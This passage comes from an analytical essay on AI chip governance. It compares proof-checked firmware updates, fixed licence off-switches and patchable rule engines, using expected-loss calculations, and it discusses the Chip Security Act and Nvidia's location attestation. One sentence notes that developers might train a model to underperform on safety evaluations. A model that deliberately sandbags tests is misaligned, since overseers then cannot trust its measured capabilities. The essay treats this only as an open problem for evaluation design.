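2. The ROM also holds a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before.
3. Engineers write version 6 and a proof that it meets the specification.
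4. The chip works out from the new code exactly what the proof has to show, checks the proof, and installs the update only if every step holds.

This design contradicts premise 5 most directly. Approvers could replace the engine as often as they liked, and the new code would still have to apply the same rule. The limits on analysing programs that Petrie and Aarne mention do not affect the chip, because the sender proves what the code does and the chip only checks the proof. Now that AI systems can write long proofs, the effort that seL4 took is no longer a serious obstacle.

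How the design handles the year-two flaw depends on what the specification says about long messages:

- *It covers them correctly.* Then version 5 could never have passed the check, and the flaw would not exist.
- *It doesn't mention them.* Version 5 passes, and so does version 6, so approvers can fix the flaw. But they could also install a version that made the hole larger, since the specification would not rule that out either.
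- *It gets them wrong.* Perhaps it says that the allowance is always enough. A corrected engine might then contradict the specification, and the chip would reject the repair for the rest of its life.

Three of the TDX flaws came from speculative execution, in which processors guess ahead. A specification that ignored it would have accepted both the faulty code and the repair. Proofs therefore remove the approvers' power only over what the specification covers, so the chips would still need signatures.

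Letting approvers amend the specification would resolve the last case, but it would also restore their power to change the rules. A fixed specification also limits what the chip can do later. If it describes only a FLOP ceiling, no update can add a rule about safety tests. If it is general enough to allow any policy that approvers send as data, the engine is trustworthy, but the approvers have as much control as before.

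The specification, the proof checker and a description of how the processor behaves would all be permanent code. If they came to 3,000 lines, the chance of no flaws would be about 22% at the flaw density assumed earlier. Proof checkers tend to be simple and heavily studied, so the true odds might be better. A flaw in this code would also do less harm than one in a signature checker, provided the chip still required signatures, because an attacker with a false proof would also need the approvers' signatures.

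### The designs compared

| Design | What it limits | What happens to the year-two flaw | New trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checker, replaceable engine | Changes to who must sign | Version 6 closes it within three months | Little, but the checker becomes permanent |
| Fixed cap on linked chips | The damage a faulty engine can do | The hidden run takes over three years, so the fix can wait | Checks on cluster size and bandwidth |
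| ROM patch slots | The size of each change and the number of changes | Stays in sold chips if the slots close at the factory; otherwise fixed if the repair fits | Patch hardware and the code that loads it |
| Fuse counter used as a cap | The number of updates | Fixed, at the cost of one step | Code that compares versions and burns fuses |
| Separate keys | Who can change numbers and who can change code | A few approvers lower the ceiling in days; the repair needs full approval | Checks on file type and range |
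| Public delay and log | Speed and secrecy | Fixed at least 30 days late, after cheats can read the repair | Checks on log entries and dates |
| Attestation | Silent updates and silent refusals | Others see which chips still have it | Code that measures firmware and signs reports |
| Permissive-only ratchet | Stricter rules | Owners who use it decline the fix | None if updates are voluntary |
| Tighten-only ratchet | Looser rules | Fixed, unless the repair loosens anything | A comparison of old and new rules |
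| Baseline ruleset | How harsh the rules can get | Closes when version 5 expires; permanent if it is in the baseline | Cluster checks and a list of approved workloads |
| Binding commitment | Outsiders' power over owners | Lasts until the next renewal | A lock with a secure clock |
| Updates with a proof | Changes that break the specification | Never ships, or gets fixed, or is permanent, depending on the specification | Proof checker, specification and processor model |

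## Choosing between small fixed logic and large patchable logic

The mixed designs limit what approvers can do, but each must still put most of its enforcing logic either in small circuits that nobody can change or in a larger engine that approvers keep patching. James Petrie has argued for both approaches, in his off-switch proposal and in the flexHEG reports he co-wrote.

### The case for small fixed logic

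Each of the thousands of security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gets its permission separately:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. At 128 bits, the nonce is so long that a repeat is practically impossible.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner passes them to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for each nonce with a private key.
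4. The block checks the signature against a public key in mask ROM and tops up its allowance of operations. Nobody can use the licence again, because the next nonce will be different.

Each block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as sending packets of data left or right, so cutting out the block stops that job too. Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one flaw, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The proposal's main adversary is a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and its harder case is a state.

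Fixed blocks also prevent later changes, so no approver can add a rule or install code that copies an owner's data. A thief with the issuer's key could write licences but could not change the logic.

### The case for patchable logic

Petrie and colleagues want updates because they expect the understanding of AI risks to change while the chips are in use. Researchers might learn, for example, that some ways of training a model are much safer than others. Chips could then allow the safer methods and block the riskier ones above a low compute limit, a rule nobody knows enough to write today. Updates would also spare governments from negotiating a new treaty for each new problem.

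Hardware changes slowly, which strengthens this case. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a change to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use. If the computation behind leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 170-fold over the combined minimum of 3.7 years and 57,000-fold over the maximum of 7.9. A ceiling fixed in hardware would be badly out of date before it covered most frontier training. Growth that fast may not last, since data centres would start to use a large share of the world's electricity, but slower growth would also keep old chips useful for longer.

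Firmware can be deployed much sooner. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimated that existing chips with certain common security features could support a firmware licence check within a year. Without new hardware, though, the check would be open to physical attack.

### A licence check still leaves someone in charge

An off-switch in fixed circuits needs no update authority, but someone must still issue licences. The off-switch proposal mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible issuers, but leaves open how the issuer should decide.

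The chips can't detect how the owner uses a licence. The fleet of 100,000 chips in the earlier example can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and an owner licensed for that amount could use it for one run above the 10²⁶ ceiling or for thirty lawful runs of 10²⁵.

Before deciding whether to renew a licence, the issuer has to find out some other way whether the owner kept to the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that renewal could depend on auditors receiving evidence of compliance. The issuer could then change the rule without anyone touching the chips. But the auditors and the issuer would decide what counted as compliance, so discretion would move from the people who sign updates to the people who issue licences.

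The power to update a chip is more dangerous than the power to issue its allowances. An update can do almost anything the hardware allows, including things the owner may not notice. An issuer can only grant or refuse an allowance, and the owner notices a refusal as soon as the current allowance runs out.

If updates and licences each need four signatures out of five, an abuser has to win over four governments to push through an update, but any two governments can shut down a rival's data centre by refusing to sign its licence. Firmware that expires gives approvers a similar power, but a missed update normally stops everyone's chips, including those of the governments that refused to sign.

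Petrie and colleagues mention that a signature from any one of several governments could be enough. Each government could then license itself, so none could cut off a rival, and the scheme would restrain thieves but not the governments.

The issuer's keys would also be a valuable target, because an attacker could steal them to unlock every chip or destroy all the copies to disable the chips for good. The off-switch proposal recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, requiring several parties to cooperate to sign, and using hardware security modules, which are devices built to guard keys. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that security researchers had broken these modules whenever they got hold of one, so the other precautions are important.

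### Comparing the expected losses

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let one unit of loss be the damage done in a year when owners who know of a flaw can ignore the rule. The expected losses over five years are then:

fixed logic: *q* × *T* + *C*

patchable logic: *n* × *w* + *a* × *H*

The example values below compare a fixed licence check with a patchable threshold checker:

- *q* is the chance that people find a flaw in the fixed logic. The licence check's 0.2 expected flaws give a chance of about 0.18.
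- *T* is the time until sound chips replace the flawed ones, here 5.8 years, the middle of the range from 3.7 to 7.9.
- *C* is the cost of outdated rules. If an outdated rule loses a fifth of its value in an average year, *C* is 1.
- *n* is the number of fixes, which is 2 for the threshold checker.
- *w* is how long each fix is pending, here three months, or 0.25 years.
- *a* is the chance that somebody gets an abusive update through.
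- *H* is the harm from that update, here 10 units.

The two designs are equally good when:

*a* = (*q* × *T* + *C* − *n* × *w*) / *H* = (1.04 + 1 − 0.5) / 10 ≈ 15%

Patchable logic is better if the chance of abuse is below the break-even chance. Replacement would take only 2.7 to 3.9 years if a corrected chip were ready to sell. Across the full range of replacement times, from 2.7 to 7.9 years, the break-even chance runs from 10% to 19%. It depends much more on *H*, the harm of an abusive update. If *H* were 50 units, the break-even chance would be 3%. Any figure for *H* is little better than a guess.

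The formula overrates patchable logic because it leaves out the permanent code that a patchable chip also has. A boot ROM as large as the licence check would have the same 18% chance of a flaw that nobody could repair. Adding the loss from such a flaw to the patchable side cuts the break-even chance to 5%.

It also favours fixed logic too much, because it leaves out abuse by the licence issuer. If wrongly refusing a licence did as much harm as an abusive update, a 10% chance of such a refusal would raise the break-even chance from 5% to 15%.

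The next table includes the boot ROM but no abuse of either kind.

| Design | Permanent flaws | Outdated rules | Waiting for fixes | Total loss | Break-even chance of an abusive update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed licence check | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | |
| Threshold checker, three months per fix | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| General rule engine, three months per fix | 1.0 | 0 | 4.3 | 5.3 | None: fixed logic is always better |
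| General rule engine, one week per fix | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3% |

If each of its 39 fixes had to wait three months, the general rule engine would have at least one known, unrepaired flaw about 86% of the time, because the waits would overlap.

One-week fixes would solve that, but the approvers would have to sign quickly. Under the earlier guesses about five approvers, requiring four signatures would make about three of the 39 fixes late. If each late fix took another three months, the total wait would rise to 1.3 years, and the general engine would do worse than the licence check even if nobody abused an update. Requiring three signatures would keep nearly every fix on time, but if somebody tried to slip an abusive change into every update, the chance of success would be 28%, far above the 3% break-even. The threshold checker avoids this problem because it needs only two fixes, and with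 four signatures the chance of abuse is about 0.1%.

Fixed logic does much better if the chip carries several different designs of the licence check. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 18% chance of a flaw that people find, and an attacker has to beat all of them. The chance that all three fail is 0.6%, and the expected loss from the fixed design falls from 2.0 to about 1.0, below the threshold checker's 1.5.

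The off-switch proposal acknowledges that a faulty block could stop lawful work. Using three different designs raises that risk, because a flaw in any one of them would be enough. If such flaws were as common as the others, there would be a 45% chance that at least one design had one. Ordinary testing should catch most of them, since they show up in honest use, but any it missed would be permanent.

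### What the rule is for and whom it has to stop

The cost of outdated rules and the number of fixes both depend on the rule.

| Rule | What changes over time | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Very little on the chip, since people decide | Fixed circuits in several designs |
| Location | The list of permitted places | A small check that reports |
| Training limit | The ceiling, and what counts towards it | A small patchable engine |
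| Safety evaluation | The tests themselves | A large patchable engine that reports |

A location check can be simple because signals can't travel faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted landmark, such as a server at a known address, within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of it. But if chips refuse to run outside permitted places, whoever operates the landmarks could disable a particular chip by ignoring its signals. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous and letting chips trust landmarks in several countries.

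Evaluations are at the other extreme. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests a developer can't defeat by training a model to underperform is a very difficult open problem. Developers would have years to prepare for a test fixed in silicon, so evaluations need frequent revision even if the engine has no bugs.

The choice also depends on the adversary. A smuggler has no reason to install a fix unless the old firmware expires, which favours an off-switch. A regulator can inspect and fine a company under domestic law, so reports may be enough. Rival states are the hardest case because they have the skill to find permanent flaws, which makes repairs more valuable, but they also fear one another's updates, which makes *H* larger.

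Whether the chip blocks work or only reports on it may matter most. An abusive update to a reporting chip might make it leak data or give false reports, but the chip would keep running. Petrie and colleagues argue that a scheme limited to verification would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. If limiting the chip to reporting cut *H* from 10 units to 1, the break-even chance would rise from 5% to 50% for the threshold checker, and from 3% to about 30% for the general engine with one-week fixes. So large patchable logic is much easier to defend on chips that only report. Petrie and colleagues similarly conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of davidad's original vision is probably to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and never to force updates on anyone.

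### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

The US Congress is now deciding on the simplest of these rules, which concerns a chip's location. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials can verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Commerce needs to require only one mechanism, and it can choose software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random, or smugglers could move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

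The Act is not yet law. It is one of three chip bills that lawmakers have considered adding to the annual defence bill, a plan Beijing denounced in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the three bills needed and that the text of the defence bill could come out within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

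In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

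Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does this job. The optional service, introduced in 2025, runs a small open-source program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program has the chip attest to its configuration, daily or on demand. The program is read-only, so it can't change how the chip works. It infers location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Attestation works on Nvidia's two newest chip generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

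On 30 November, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud companies, covering more than 100,000 chips. This was a business decision and required no new control over the hardware.

Neither the Act's mechanism nor Nvidia's tool needs a rule engine that blocks anything. By the reasoning above, a small patchable check is the right choice for both, since the rule is stable and an abusive update could do limited harm. The Act also rules out waiting for new circuits, because it requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and embedded off-switches would first need years of design work.

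Reporting doesn't prevent the use of smuggled chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. A smuggler can choose not to install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia might notice that a chip had stopped reporting, but the chip would still run. Location checks also miss customers who rent a chip that is where it should be. A Commerce Department rule announced on 16 November deals with these rentals separately, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

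If reports fail to stop smuggling, Congress may want chips that block use. Nvidia opposes this and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that let officials read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the official access made people distrust it. An off-switch differs from the Clipper Chip because it needs no secrets on the chip and gives nobody access to data. But the comparison with the car dealer is fair, since the issuer of licences could stop a machine that someone else had bought.

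Fixed circuits would suit a blocking rule aimed at smugglers, but they would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to reach most frontier chips. A firmware licence check would be quicker because it could run on chips already in service. Nvidia could still replace that check, because its key signs the firmware, and a regulator would presumably issue the licences, so chip owners would depend on the discretion of both.
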